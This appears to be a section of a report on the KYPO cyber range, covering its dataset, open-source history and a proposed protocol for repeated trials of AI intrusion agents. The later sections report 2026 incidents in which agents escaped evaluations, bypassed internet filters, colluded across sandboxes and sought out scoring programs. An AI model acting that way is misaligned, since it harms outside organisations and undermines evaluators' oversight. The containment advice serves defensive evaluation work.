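The March 2019 exercise left a public record. The dataset, *Traffic and Log Data Captured During a Cyber Defense Exercise* (2020), takes up 274.5 MB in compressed form and covers both days. It contains three kinds of records:

| Records | Number |
|---|---|
| Network flows, which summarise who communicated with whom | 469,113 |
| Linux log entries | 6,083,409 |
| Windows log entries | 2,901,154 |

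It also includes a map of the network, the gateway's configuration, the attackers' address ranges and the schedule of attacks. All 20 learners consented to publication. Anonymisation often damages real security data, but the researchers didn't need it because the names and documents in the exercise were fictitious.

The Windows logs are a notable addition because KYPO's classroom command logging doesn't cover Windows. But the dataset has large gaps. The researchers captured traffic only at the central gateway, so they missed any traffic that stayed inside a Blue team's network. If an attacker moved between two desktops in that network, the movement would appear only in the logs of those two machines. The dataset has no logs from the firewalls, the gateway or the tablets. The rules forbade participants to change the logging on their machines, but if someone did, entries were lost until the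 support team noticed.

The flows identify a machine by its translated address, while the logs use its management address, so an analyst has to match the two with the network map. A bigger difficulty is that the published schedule is only a plan, and the files don't list when each attack actually began or whether it succeeded. An analyst who wants to test an intrusion detector would have to reconstruct those details from the records.

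Tovarňák and colleagues overstate the realism of the data when they call it equal to data from real enterprise networks. The operating systems and applications were real, but a handful of people played the employees, and few companies face 16 scheduled rounds of attack in six hours. A detector trained on this dataset would probably be calibrated to far too high a rate of attacks.

### Why an exercise is not a repeatable trial

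In 2015, Čeleda and colleagues wrote that organisers could repeat a tutorial many times but that "an exercise is a one-off event". Two years later, the same group made repetition the fifth phase of an exercise. Both statements are reasonable, because the team could rebuild the network and reuse the script but couldn't repeat what people did during the exercise.

The Red team's approach to attacking varied most. In the 2017 account, the team had to keep to its script so that every Blue team faced the same load. By 2019, the organisers were encouraging Red team members to be creative, and they adapted their attacks to the defences they met. This makes for better training, since real attackers also adapt, but it makes scores harder to compare because Blue teams may have faced different attacks.

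Each run also had new defenders, who changed their networks on the first day, so the attackers never faced the same targets twice. A team could not have repeated the exercise under the same conditions, because it would have remembered the attacks.

Teams in the same run also influenced each other, because they shared one group of attackers, watched each other's scores and were supposed to cooperate as part of the story. The attempts of five teams in identical networks were therefore not independent. Even if they had been, 120 learners in teams of four make only about 30 attempts in three years.

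Repeated trials would need a score that doesn't depend on who is marking. Parts of Cyber Czech would suit such trials, especially its identical networks and automatic service checks. An evaluator would have to replace the human defenders with fixed defences or a program, and the points awarded by judges with automated checks. These changes would remove what made the exercise valuable as training.

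Researchers have tried something closer to this on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026) contains records from two months of repeated runs in which autonomous agents attacked and defended a fictional network. The researchers varied the attackers' strategies, the simulated users and the network layout to see how the defending agents' results changed, which would be impractical to do with human teams for two months.

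### Team exercises in the open-source version

The version of KYPO that the university released in 2020 may have needed additions to run Cyber Czech. In the 2017 architecture that Tovarňák and his co-authors described, several defending teams could each have a sandbox while a single team attacked them all. The released version belonged to a newer generation, and CONCORDIA, the consortium that helped fund the release, described support for team exercises as a future possibility.

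The released components fit that description. KYPO's training service is for individuals, and none of the other documented services is designed to record a Red team's penalties or a referee's marks, or to send injects from a fictional journalist. An institution could still have built the networks with KYPO and run the rest of the exercise with other tools.

Masaryk University later held at least one defence exercise on the platform. In its *Resilient and Ready*, employees of the energy company ČEZ defend against attacks modelled on Industroyer2, malware that targets electricity networks, and CaddyWiper, which destroys data. But the university had KYPO's developers on hand, so its success doesn't show that an outside institution could have done the same with only the public release.

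## Open-source release, European projects and the move to CyberRangeCZ

CONCORDIA (2020) announced on 12 November 2020 that KYPO was open source. CONCORDIA was a research consortium of more than 50 universities, companies and public bodies, including Masaryk University, with funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. The university published the code on GitLab, a Git repository hosting service. Snellings wrongly dates the release to 2017, and may have confused it with the year the developers described the platform's design.

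The university also released Cyber Sandbox Creator, and Vykopal and colleagues reported in 2021 that both programs came with documentation and example trainings.

Jakub Čegan, who managed KYPO, said in the announcement that many universities and organisations could not afford to develop or buy a range. A year later, in Masaryk University's *Tým z MU přetváří svět kyberbezpečnosti* (2021), he said that giving the platform away had seemed right.

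The release made the software free, but adopters still had to pay for servers and for someone who understood OpenStack. CONCORDIA claimed that the release removed the high cost typical of cyber ranges, though in a longer announcement it acknowledged that writing exercises takes considerable time.

### What the MIT licence covers

KYPO's code is under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive open-source licences. Anyone may run, copy and change the program, and give away or sell the result. For example, a company could add features to KYPO and sell the new version without publishing its changes. Whoever passes on a copy must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The authors accept no liability if the software fails.

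This licence applies to KYPO's own code, but a working sandbox contains a lot of other people's work.

A scenario normally has its own Git repository, and its author chooses the licence. CONCORDIA promised an open format for scenarios, which means that anyone can read and edit the files, but an open format does not give permission to republish them. If an author uploads an exercise without a licence, other people generally have no right to adapt it and distribute their version. Authors who want colleagues to reuse an exercise should therefore add a licence file.

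Windows is the most awkward case because Microsoft sets the terms for using it. Instructors have been able to put Windows machines in a sandbox since release 21.04, according to CONCORDIA's *New release of KYPO Cyber Range Platform brings support for Windows machines*, but a licence for one laptop doesn't cover 20 virtual desktops on a server. Microsoft's free evaluation copies expire, so an image built from one could stop working properly partway through a long series of tests.

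Institutions can partly avoid this problem by sharing the Packer files for a Windows image instead of the image itself. Each institution then supplies its own copy of Windows, but the resulting images may differ. Institutions can share Debian images directly, so it is much easier for other laboratories to repeat a test exactly when the targets run Linux.

Suppliers of third-party tools can also change their terms. In August 2023, HashiCorp moved future versions of Terraform from an open-source licence to one that restricts competing products, and KYPO's developers replaced it with OpenTofu in 2024. HashiCorp made the same change to Packer, which builds KYPO's base boxes, and to Vagrant, which Cyber Sandbox Creator needs. A university that uses these tools for its own classes is unlikely to be affected, but a company that sells a hosted range should read the new terms.

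### The European projects

CONCORDIA, one of four pilot projects for a European network of cybersecurity centres, contributed the most to KYPO. Masaryk University credits it with making the release possible, and the consortium also promoted KYPO and its open content format to a working group on cyber ranges.

The pilots took different approaches to cooperation between ranges. CONCORDIA favoured sharing exercises over connecting ranges. If a German university wrote an exercise about phishing, a Czech one could download the files and run it on its own servers. Another pilot, ECHO, developed a federated range, which Snellings describes as a marketplace for cyber range services. Its portal sets up a scenario across several connected ranges. This is useful if one range has equipment the others lack, but every participating range has to be available at the same time.

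CONCORDIA's approach suits repeated trials much better. Several laboratories can each build the same test from the same files, and a fault in one laboratory doesn't stop the others.

Masaryk University says that its team also took part in a third pilot, CyberSec4Europe, and that both this project and CONCORDIA aimed to improve cybersecurity education. It is unclear whether CyberSec4Europe funded any part of KYPO.

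Masaryk University reported on KYPO's tenth anniversary that the team had joined two more projects by 2023. In REWIRE, the team helped create training for the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, a list of typical security jobs and the skills they require. In CHESS, it exchanged knowledge and training with Estonia.

CHESS covers much more than cyber ranges. ČT24's *Estonsko a Brno společně pracují na ochraně před kvantovým hackováním* lists six areas of work, including connected devices, blockchain and encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The area closest to KYPO is the human side of security, which the project's coordinator, Václav Matyáš, considers a Moravian strength. REWIRE and CHESS probably gave KYPO more users and exercises, but little new code.

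KYPO also won a prize from the European Commission's Innovation Radar in October 2021. According to CONCORDIA's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform is the European Commission’s Innovation Radar Prize Winner*, the category was for technologies that could significantly affect their field. The prize therefore recognised KYPO's potential and isn't evidence that many institutions were using it.

### Who installed KYPO

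*SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024), a paper about another training platform, says that other institutions can deploy KYPO in their own facilities because its software is free and open. Brno University of Technology and the Swedish Defence Research Agency had both deployed it by 2021, but neither seems to have made it their main platform.

Brno University of Technology has its own teaching platform, the Brno University of Technology Cyber Arena (BUTCA). Janek (2024), in *Modulární aplikace pro správu kybernetických polygonů*, designed a second version of it because new requirements called for extensive changes to its core. In July 2024 the university also began a project, funded until the end of 2026, to create a modular platform that would offer a cyber range as a service. The university chose to develop its own software even though KYPO's code was free and its developers worked in the same city.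 It may have had good reasons, such as wanting a product it controls.

The Swedish agency already had its own range, Crate, and used it for its two months of experiments with autonomous attackers and defenders.

The fullest record of outside use comes from Cylab, the Belgian military academy's laboratory. Snellings worked with Cylab on a thesis about KYPO, finished in May 2023, for which he used KYPO Lite on a desktop computer. Two and a half years later, Bokri installed the full platform on a server there for his capacity test.

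### The comparison with CyTrONE

CyTrONE is an open-source training platform from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Its CyRIS component, like KYPO, builds virtual networks automatically from text descriptions.

*A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) briefly compares KYPO with CyTrONE. It credits both with automation, but finds that KYPO concentrates on ordinary IT and that CyTrONE has no built-in support for industrial protocols, which controllers and sensors use to exchange readings and commands. It also criticises CyTrONE for lacking a way to assess the human side of an exercise.

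The criticism of KYPO is fair for the released software, whose standard components are for ordinary computers and networks. But KYPO's developers had also worked on industrial systems. Cyber Czech included industrial control systems by 2017, and by 2020 the developers had built a training room with real industrial controllers. Outside institutions can't easily reproduce this work because the control panels are physical equipment and don't come with the software.

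The paper also uses the comparison to introduce a new platform, which it presents as the only one in its table to explicitly integrate red, blue and green teams. From 2015, KYPO hosted exercises with all three, plus a white team, although the organisers ran much of the teamwork outside the software. The paper doesn't measure how fast KYPO and CyTrONE build a network or how often they fail, so it is little help to an evaluator choosing between them.

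### Linking several ranges

Snellings wanted users of one range to be able to reach specialised equipment in another, such as a simulated satellite. He connected the ranges with OpenVPN, a free program that creates an encrypted tunnel between two computers over the internet.

He put one end of the tunnel on the sandbox's router. If a machine at 192.168.20.5 sends a message to 192.168.2.246, which belongs to the other range, the message goes to the router as usual. The router matches the address to the remote network, encrypts the message and sends it through the tunnel. Messages to any other outside address still go to the internet. The machines behind the router need no special software.

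There are two ways to connect more than two ranges. Each range can open a single tunnel to a central gateway, but then the whole system stops if the gateway fails. Alternatively, each range can have a tunnel to every other range. With *n* ranges, this requires

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

tunnels, so ten ranges need 45. If one range fails, the others can still communicate. Snellings chose this second design because he saw little practical difference between the two, apart from the extra server that a gateway needs.

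Setting up 45 tunnels by hand would be tedious and error-prone, so he automated most of the work. He wrote an Ansible role that installs OpenVPN on the router, copies the secret keys and starts the connections. He also wrote a Python program that reads a list of ranges with their addresses. For each pair, the program generates a key, picks a port and tunnel addresses, and sets which end waits for the other to connect. It then produces a folder of settings for each range. The ranges do not all have to use KYPO.

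#### The test

Snellings had one desktop computer with 48 GB of memory, enough for one copy of KYPO Lite. He therefore set up a tunnel between a KYPO sandbox and an ordinary virtual machine on the same computer. In the first test, the virtual machine waited for a connection and the sandbox's router opened it. In the second, they swapped roles. The tunnel worked both times, and each end could get a reply from the other's network.

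In the second test, the router used the wrong connection because Snellings had configured both of its connections to lead to the same remote network. He deleted the incorrect route and restarted the connection.

These tests show that a KYPO sandbox can join an OpenVPN tunnel. This is useful but unsurprising, since the sandbox's router is an ordinary Linux machine. Snellings never connected two KYPO installations, but assumed that this would work because each role had worked separately.

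#### Obstacles to real use

One step remained manual. While the sandbox waits for the connection, the operator has to add a route to it on the OpenStack router. KYPO assigns the necessary addresses at random, so this is only possible after the build. Snellings thought the step could not be automated, although he claims full automation in his conclusion. A script that looked up the addresses in OpenStack after each build could probably automate it.

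He also expected the preparation to be very similar for ranges in different places, which seems too optimistic. His virtual machine was on the same local network as OpenStack and could reach the sandbox's router at 100.100.100.3 after he added a route. That address belongs to a block reserved for internet providers' internal networks, so the public internet doesn't carry traffic to it. The operator of a distant range would have to forward the connection from a public address.

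The secret keys are a more serious problem. Snellings placed them in the provisioning folder and then described uploading the project to a public GitLab repository, where anyone could have copied them. This did no harm in a test on one computer, but in real use it would defeat the encryption. The tunnels also use a fixed key, so OpenVPN does not negotiate a new one for each connection. Someone who recorded the traffic and later obtained the key could read all of it. A real installation should use certificates, which Snellings mentions as an alternative.

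Every linked network also needs a different range of addresses. If two universities both build `small-sandbox`, each has a server at 10.10.20.5. If one university sent a message to the other's server, its own router would deliver the message to the local server instead. One of the universities would have to change the addresses in its topology definition before linking the two sandboxes.

This makes linking poorly suited to repeated trials, which need the same files at every site. A tunnel also gives an attacker in one range a path into the other, so an AI intrusion agent that broke out of its task could reach a second institution's machines. Linking makes more sense for a training exercise that needs a particular piece of equipment.

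Snellings found that two pools on the same KYPO installation are even harder to connect. Their internal networks use the same addresses, so his tunnel can't distinguish them. OpenStack's firewall also stops the pools' management machines from contacting each other unless an operator adds rules to allow it. These barriers are useful when sandboxes need to stay isolated.

### The plans of 2023

A few weeks after CONCORDIA ended in March 2023, Masaryk University set out its plans for KYPO in the anniversary article. The university wanted a foundation to govern the platform, pay for development and negotiate with European institutions. It hoped that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the EU's cybersecurity competence centre would adopt KYPO.

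The university also planned a marketplace inside the platform, where users could download free exercises and parts of exercises. Selected administrators would check contributions, and automatic tests would help keep the quality high. Regularly rebuilding every exercise might have revealed missing packages, a common problem with sandbox definitions, before instructors built broken sandboxes.

The results differ considerably from these plans:

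| Plan in April 2023 | Present state |
|---|---|
| A foundation to govern and finance KYPO | Active development of KYPO has ended, and the university's notice mentions no foundation |
| A marketplace inside the platform | None of KYPO's documented components is a marketplace; users share files through Git |
| Support for Amazon's cloud first, and for Microsoft's | KYPO still requires OpenStack |
| Open exercises that anyone can edit | Open file formats and published examples |
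| CyberRangecz as a brand for services that run on KYPO | CyberRangeCZ is now the name of the successor platform |

The foundation probably mattered most, because KYPO depended on one university's team and a series of fixed-term projects. A foundation could have paid someone to fix bugs and test new versions of OpenStack between grants, work that seldom appeals to research funders.

The *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025), from an outside body, the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), partly substitutes for the marketplace. It helps buyers compare ranges and includes open-source alternatives, but an institution that finds a platform this way still has to find or write the exercises.

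### The end of KYPO's development

Development continued after CONCORDIA's funding ended. Shortly before the consortium ended, the university had published version 22.12, which included 54 changes, according to Masaryk University's *New release of KYPO CRP makes training preparation easier* (2023). One was an automatic check that KYPO was recording events and commands.

Version 24.06 followed in June 2024, so active development ended after that. Masaryk University announced the end in an undated notice that gives no reason. The loss of European funding may have contributed, but the team kept working for at least 15 months without CONCORDIA funding. Moving the work to a new name also suited the university, which already sold its services as CyberRangeCZ.

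KYPO's code and documentation remain public, and existing installations continue to run. Anyone may repair or improve the code under the MIT licence, but adopters can no longer count on the original team to do it. If someone discovers a security hole in the portal, or a new version of OpenStack breaks the installer, adopters may have to fix the problem themselves. They should also keep their own copies of KYPO's repositories.

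Masaryk University's *Cybersecurity Education and Training Research Center (CYBER-EDU)* describes a project that runs from September 2026 to the end of 2030. The Interior Ministry, which paid for the first version of KYPO, is funding it. Masaryk University's partners are Brno University of Technology, the University of Hradec Králové and the University of Defence. The project's stated goal is to develop people's skills, and one of its subjects is hands-on training, so it would be an obvious user of KYPO's successor even if it pays for no software.

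### The CyberRangeCZ Platform

Masaryk University calls the CyberRangeCZ Platform, which has its own website, an enhanced successor that "maintains compatibility" with KYPO. The university's notice doesn't give the platform's launch date, owner or latest release. The name suggests that the university or people close to it run the platform, since CyberRangecz was the university's own brand in 2023.

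The MIT licence would let the successor's developers reuse all of KYPO's code, provided they keep the required notices, and publish their additions under stricter terms or not at all. They cannot revoke the permission that came with existing copies of KYPO. An institution that plans to modify the successor should therefore read the licence in each of the successor's repositories. It should also check which clouds the current release supports before buying hardware.

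"Compatibility" would be most useful if it meant that the successor accepts KYPO's sandbox and training definitions unchanged, so that old exercises still work. It could also mean that programs written to control KYPO can control the successor, which would matter to someone who had automated a long series of tests. Or it could mean that an operator can upgrade an existing installation and keep its users, pools and results.

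The university probably means the definitions, because they represent years of work by teachers and exercise designers. But KYPO's format changed over time, so a definition from 2021 might fail on the successor even if one from 2024 works.

The successor might also build a different sandbox from the same file. It might use newer base boxes, connect the management network differently or log commands in another format. An institution can check by building one of its own exercises on both platforms and comparing the routes, installed packages and recorded commands.

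## Running repeated trials of an AI intrusion agent on KYPO

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial of a language-model agent on KYPO or the CyberRangeCZ Platform. In such an agent, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses the commands and reads the results. Research on these agents is plentiful elsewhere. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, collected 81 papers, 66 of them from 2025 and the first half of 2026. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.)

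The closest work on KYPO itself came just before this boom. Boháček's thesis, *Automation of a Red Team in KYPO cyber range* (2022), presented Cryton, a tool that automates the attackers' work in exercises. Martin Drašar, who reviewed the thesis and worked on the project behind Cryton, gave the thesis the lowest passing grade but thought the tool was its best part.

Drašar and two colleagues at Masaryk University later wrote software for the AICA Challenge I, a competition between autonomous agents. *Funkční vzorek platformy pro testování autonomních kyberbezpečnostních systémů* (Drašar, Ruman and Sadlek, 2025) describes this work briefly. It is unclear whether the competition used KYPO. In *Laying the Groundwork for Cybersecurity Autonomy* (2026), Drašar, Ruman and Sadlek argue that meaningful autonomy is still hard to achieve, even with the best language models. That already looks too pessimistic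 for attacks. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent took over four of the five computers in a Windows test network.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg and Sommestad (2026) used Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, to evaluate agents that respond to intrusions. They thanked three colleagues for setting up and maintaining the network.

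A procedure for KYPO can therefore only be a proposal, built from features that its documentation describes:

1. Fix the sandbox definition, the images and the agent's settings.
2. Build a sandbox and check that it works and that an attacker can solve it.
3. Close the sandbox's route to the internet.
4. Give the agent a starting machine, a goal and a budget, but no hints or levels.
5. Score the trial from the state of the target machines as well as from submitted answers.
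6. Save the logs.
7. Delete the sandbox and build a new one.

An evaluator who uses the successor would first have to confirm that each feature still works the same way.

### Fixing the conditions

An evaluator should use one pool for the whole experiment, because every sandbox in a pool comes from the same revision of the definition. If she corrects a mistake in the definition partway through, she should restart the trial count in a new pool. She should also build the sandboxes from saved disk images to keep their software the same.

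The researcher should record the agent's exact model version, instructions, tools and settings, because a provider may replace a model without changing its name. One setting, the temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses words. Setting it to zero doesn't make every trial the same, because even a slightly slower reply from a server can change the agent's next command. Deng and colleagues set it to zero and still ran each test three times, because they considered penetration testing inherently non-deterministic.

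### Checking a fresh sandbox

When the portal marks all three stages of a build as finished, the build has run without reporting an error. The web server may still not respond, or the deliberate weakness may no longer exist.

One check is to end the playbook with a request to each service. If a service doesn't respond, KYPO should mark the third stage as failed. Masaryk University describes no ready-made check of this kind, so whoever runs the trials has to write one.

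The second check is to run a complete scripted solution, perhaps with a tool like Cryton. This changes the sandbox, so she has to use a spare one and delete it afterwards. Solving one sandbox at the start of each series and another at the end would show whether the exercise had stopped working in between. It wouldn't prove that every sandbox was solvable, so she still needs to run the first check on all of them.

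The scripted solution also gives her a baseline. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 15 prototype attackers, recommends creating baselines because success rates are hard to interpret without them. An agent that does nothing is another useful baseline, because if it earns any points, there is a mistake in the scoring.

### The starting machine

The agent needs a machine to run its commands from. One option is a machine inside the organisation's network, as if an attacker had already compromised an employee's computer. Penetration testers call this an assumed breach. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested language-model agents this way on networks that use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. Because an assumed breach skips the first break-in, it doesn't test whether the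 agent could have got into the network by itself.

In KYPO, a program can reach the starting machine by SSH through the proxy and the management machine (MAN). Masaryk University describes two kinds of keys for this, a user key for a single sandbox and a management key for the whole pool. An agent that obtained the management key could log in to other agents' sandboxes, so the agent's program should never have access to that key.

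The evaluator also has to check which networks are open to users. KYPO treats a network as open unless its `accessible_by_user` setting is `False`. In `small-sandbox`, she would leave the home network open and close the server's network. If she leaves the server's network open too, the agent may be able to bypass the router it was supposed to get through.

The tools on the starting machine can change the result considerably. When Deng and colleagues gave one agent the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked, its success rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. The Kali image in KYPO's 2021 list dates from 2019, so an agent trained on recent documentation might type options that the old tools don't recognise, and fail for a reason largely unrelated to its skill. The evaluator can install newer tools, but must then use the same ones in every trial.

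### Budget and goal

A budget can limit time, commands or the amount of text the model processes. A time limit is the easiest to understand, but it penalises an agent when the server or the model's provider is slow. The best choice is probably a limit on text or commands, with a generous time limit to end trials that get stuck.

Budget size matters because agents waste effort. Deng and colleagues studied 200 failed attempts and found that some agents forgot passwords they had already found, while others pursued one unpromising route until they ran out of room for more text. A larger budget might help the second kind of attempt succeed, but not the first.

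Before the first trial, the evaluator should also decide what counts as a failure. If the model's provider has an outage, she can reasonably discard the trial and run another. If the agent crashes its own starting machine, that is a failure. If the model refuses to attack anything, she should count the refusal separately, because it doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. If she made these decisions after seeing the results, she could favour one agent, even without meaning to.

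### Withholding the students' help

The levels and hints in a KYPO training definition would give an agent much of the solution. If the task in one level is to find the version of a certain service, the agent can infer that the service matters, and the next level shows what to do afterwards.

Agents seem to need the most help with deciding what to do next, which was their weakest stage in PentestEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues cover in their survey. PentestEval tests the stages of an attack separately, with 346 tasks, and agents averaged 0.41. If KYPO's levels decide the next step for an agent, the trial no longer measures its ability to do so.

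The evaluator still needs a training definition, because users download their SSH settings from a level in a training session. She can write one with a single level that states the final goal and has no hints or worked solution. Her own program then collects the settings and submits the agent's answer, so the agent never sees the portal or the network map.

KYPO's published exercises are a poor choice for trials because their solutions are public and a model may have learned them. CTFusion, another benchmark in the survey, detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% after its developers removed those cases. A new, private scenario avoids this problem for a while, but if several evaluators share it, they will eventually have to replace it.

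KYPO's *Sharing sandbox between two players* explains how a second player, acting as an attacker, can enter a trainee's sandbox unnoticed through a machine that doesn't appear on the map. An evaluator could adapt this to put a defender in the sandbox with the agent. A program with fixed rules would be a better first choice than a human defender, who would make the trials much harder to compare.

### Scoring from the target machines

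A correct answer is not enough evidence to judge an agent, because it doesn't show how the agent obtained it. An agent may also take control of a server but run out of budget before it submits an answer.

The survey by He and colleagues criticises benchmarks that record only success or failure, because such scores can't separate real skill from adaptation to a particular test. One of the benchmarks it covers, AutoPenBench, gives partial credit for milestones. In a KYPO sandbox with a database server, the milestones might look like this:

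| Milestone | Evidence on the machines | Submitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached the server's network | The router's record of connections | None |
| It gained an ordinary account on the server | The server's login records | A random value that this account can read |
| It gained administrator rights | A change to a protected file | A random value that only an administrator can read |
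| It reached the goal | A database entry with the requested new text | The entry's old text |

The random values can come from `variables.yml`, which makes an answer from an earlier trial worthless in the next one.

The scoring program must be out of the agent's reach, because an agent with administrator rights on a server can delete login records or change a program that runs there. The evaluator should cut off the agent's access before examining the server. She can log in over the management network, unless she blocked it to keep the agent out. She can also have OpenStack copy the server's disk, then read the copy on another machine. This is slower, but it doesn't depend on software the agent could have altered.

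The agent may reach the goal by a route the researcher hadn't planned. If the route relied on a mistake in the exercise, such as an open management network, the researcher should report the trial separately and fix the mistake. If the route would also work in a real company, the trial counts as a success.

### Saving the logs and starting again

KYPO's command log lacks command output, but this is easy to recover for an agent because the program that runs it handles every command and reply. That program should save the commands, the replies and the model's own text. Deng and colleagues could classify their 200 failures only because they had such records. Two researchers classified the failures independently, then settled their disagreements.

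The evaluator also needs records that the agent didn't produce, such as network traffic from the routers and logs from the targets. KYPO gives every sandbox a unique identifier that playbooks can use. If she puts that identifier and the revision of the sandbox definition in each file's name, she can later match the agent's commands to what happened on the servers. Full traffic captures take up a lot of space and shouldn't share a disk with the sandboxes.

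After copying the records to another computer, she deletes the sandbox. KYPO locks a sandbox while it belongs to a training session, so she has to unlock it before deleting it individually. Clicking through these steps for every trial would be tedious. In KYPO's instructions for a second player, the user copies a login token from the browser and sends a request directly to the service, so a program could probably build and delete sandboxes the same way.

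Some agents save notes between tasks, and an agent that remembers a password or a route from its first trial has an advantage in its second. The evaluator therefore has to delete these notes as well as start a new sandbox. She should also check the proxy and the head server from time to time, because every sandbox uses them and KYPO doesn't rebuild them between trials.

### Keeping the agent inside the range

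The model behind an agent usually runs on its developer's servers, because large models need far more computing power than a typical cyber range has and many developers don't release their models. The range therefore needs an internet connection that carries only the model's text.

The safest arrangement puts the agent's program on a separate computer, the controller:

```
model's servers <--> controller --SSH--> proxy --> MAN --> starting machine
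```

The controller sends the latest output to the model, receives the next command, and passes it to the starting machine. No machine in the sandbox needs internet access. A firewall allows the controller to contact only the model's address and the KYPO proxy.

The agent can still get out through the controller. The controller's program must treat the model's text only as commands for the starting machine and never run any of it locally. SSH can also forward other programs' traffic, which Masaryk University documents for uses such as opening a Windows desktop, so the evaluator should disable forwarding during trials. She should also switch off web search and any other online tools offered by the model's provider, because they run on the provider's servers, where her firewall can't block them.

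Some agents have to run on the starting machine, so a machine the agent controls needs a connection out of the sandbox. The evaluator can set up a relay that accepts only requests to the model and adds the secret account key itself. Direct access to the model's address would be riskier because other services may share that address. The evaluator also needs to block name lookups. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in training had bypassed a filter on such lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

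### Closing the sandbox

A KYPO sandbox has a default route to the internet. KYPO CRP promises that everything in a sandbox runs "without affecting the external infrastructure", but this is true only after the operator closes that route. By contrast, U.S. Cyber Range's *Cyber Range Network Restrictions* explains that the range blocks all outgoing traffic, so students can't even test whether an outside computer responds.

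The MAN is the sandbox's only link to the outside. The evaluator should put the block just beyond it, in OpenStack's firewall, because an agent that took over the MAN could remove a block on that machine. The firewall should let the MAN answer connections from the proxy but not start any of its own, and it should stop one sandbox's MAN from contacting another's.

The build may need the internet to download packages, so she closes the route only after building the sandbox. She then tests the block by trying to contact a server she owns on the internet from every machine, both by name and by IP address. The trial starts only if every attempt fails. If she builds from complete saved images, she can keep the route closed from the beginning.

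During a trial, the firewall should record every blocked attempt to reach an outside address, and someone should be able to suspend all the machines at once. An agent may make such an attempt for a harmless reason, such as downloading a tool, but the record would give the first warning if it was trying to leave the range.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents reached real organisations' systems during tests several times in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

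OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another evaluation that month. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. An agent that goes looking for the scorer may damage other people's systems as well as the result, so an evaluator has two reasons to keep the scorer away from the agent.

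None of these incidents is reported to have involved KYPO, but an evaluator in a hurry could easily leave KYPO's route to the internet open. Evaluators also need to check separately that agents in different sandboxes can't exchange messages, because their attempts would then no longer be independent.

### What ten trials can show

On the UK AI Security Institute's own range, one agent succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and a newer agent in 6 of 10. Ten trials are too few to be sure that the newer agent is better, even though its success rate was twice as high.

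A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of trials. If *p* is the observed share of successes and *n* the number of trials, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10, the middle of the interval is 35.6% and each end is 24.8 percentage points away. The following table adds similar success rates from 42 trials:

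| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 13 of 42 | 31% | 19% to 46% |
| 25 of 42 | 60% | 44% to 73% |

The first two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so both agents could have a true success rate of 45%.

Fisher's exact test compares the two agents directly. Together they had 9 successes in 20 trials. If the agents were equally good, every way of distributing the successes among the trials would be equally likely. Of the 167,960 ways, 62,120 give a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6, so the *p*-value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. Equally good agents would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

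This doesn't show that the agents are equal, because ten trials each would usually be too few to detect even a large difference. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would give *p* below 0.05 only about 12% of the time.

### How many trials to run

The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test, and researchers often aim for 80%. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *m*, a standard formula gives the number of trials for each agent:

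*n* = (1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

For 30% and 60%, the average is 45% and the formula gives about 42 trials per agent. Fisher's test is more conservative than the test behind this formula, and the usual correction raises the number to about 49. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more trials, about 356 per agent for 30% versus 40%.

The evaluator should choose the number of trials in advance and report all of them. If she checks the *p*-value after each trial and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, she will find differences between equal agents much more than 5% of the time.

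Reporting only the best attempt causes a different problem, because readers can easily mistake the result for the success rate of a single attempt. Deng and colleagues, following earlier work, compared existing agents by the best of three runs. On a single network, an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657), and an agent with a 60% chance would do so 94% of the time. These figures are useful to a defender who expects three attacks. For their own agent, Deng and colleagues also gave the mean, which was 89% on the web challenges, compared with 91% for the best run.

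Even 42 trials on one network measure an agent's success only on that network. The agent might do well there because it happens to have information about the database software. To compare agents more generally, the evaluator needs to test them on several networks.

### Server time

KYPO has no published build time, so this estimate assumes that building and checking a sandbox takes 30 minutes. The agent then has two hours, and scoring, copying the logs and deleting the sandbox take another 30 minutes. Each trial therefore occupies its share of the server for three hours.

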